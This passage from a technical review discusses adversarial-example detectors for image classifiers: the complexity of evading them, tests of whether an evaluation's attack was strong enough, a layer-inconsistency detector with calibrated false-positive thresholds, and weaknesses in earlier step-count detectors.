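The result does not carry over to BIM. A BIM run has a fixed cap on its steps, so an attacker can check any candidate quickly by running the detector on it. This removes the hard "for all" condition and puts evasion in NP, the same class as attacking the network without a detector. This follows from Marro and Lombardi's results, which place attacks on any polynomial-time classifier in NP.

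Measuring the distance with BIM also loses the guarantee for changes up to ε, because an adversarial example can pass the detector whenever BIM misses the nearby decision boundary. The exact solver used to build UG100 left many cases unresolved even on small networks, so an exact solver can't replace BIM on large ones.

### What a credible test includes

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test for a weak attack. They modify the classifier so that it is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed distance, then run the original evaluation's attack on it. If the attack doesn't find one, it was too weak to support any claim about the real defence.

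One way to test an attack is to run it on a classifier that is known to have adversarial examples. For each test image, the evaluator keeps every layer of the network except the last and trains a new final layer to separate two classes. One class contains the image and random points near it, and the other contains random points at exactly the allowed distance. Once the new layer separates these points perfectly, every point in the second class is an adversarial example by construction. The evaluator also tries random search with about as many queries as the attack uses. If random search succeeds too, the test was too easy to show much about the attack.

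Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples, so the attack has to find a misclassified input that the detector also accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still succeed if the detector rarely rejects anything. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an example that the detector flags, which shows whether the attack takes the detector into account. A credible attack must pass both versions. The same test could be applied to a step-count detector by continuing to run its counter-attack on the original network.

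Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors, and eleven evaluations failed. They broke two of those eleven defences with stronger attacks; other researchers had already broken the other nine. They list discontinuities and vanishing gradients among the reasons that an attack can fail on a vulnerable network. A step count has no useful gradient, so Zhao and colleagues' reason for not attacking it directly does not establish that the detector is robust.

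More recently, researchers have also paid closer attention to false positives. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) propose a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers instead of measuring boundary distance. It combines two scores. For the first, small auxiliary networks reconstruct the values at earlier layers from those at the last one, and large errors concentrated in a few layers raise the score. The second measures how much the output changes under slight, learned transformations of the image, relative to the change in the layers before it.

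The idea is based on a comparison of altered images with their originals across 12 pairings of networks and data sets. For 87.5% of attacked images, the change in the network's internal values grew unusually fast between at least two consecutive layers. The same happened for 3.6% of images altered by harmless transformations.

Yun and colleagues build the detector using only benign images, which they split into three groups. They use one to train the auxiliary networks, one to put the two scores on a common scale, and one to set the threshold. With 999 images in the last group and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If new benign images come from the same source, the expected false positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

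They evaluate the detector on convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using adaptive attacks, low false positive rates and benign images that differ from those used for calibration. They also check whether the gradients of the adaptive attack's objective are usable, which addresses the problem that Zimmermann and colleagues identified. The designers ran these tests themselves, so the detector still needs an independent attempt to break it.

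Neither of the two step-count detectors described earlier has met this standard. Yu and colleagues attacked their detector with knowledge of its criteria, but it failed the independent re-evaluation in 2020. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs with adaptive attacks from a single family, did not check whether those attacks were strong enough, and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 10%.
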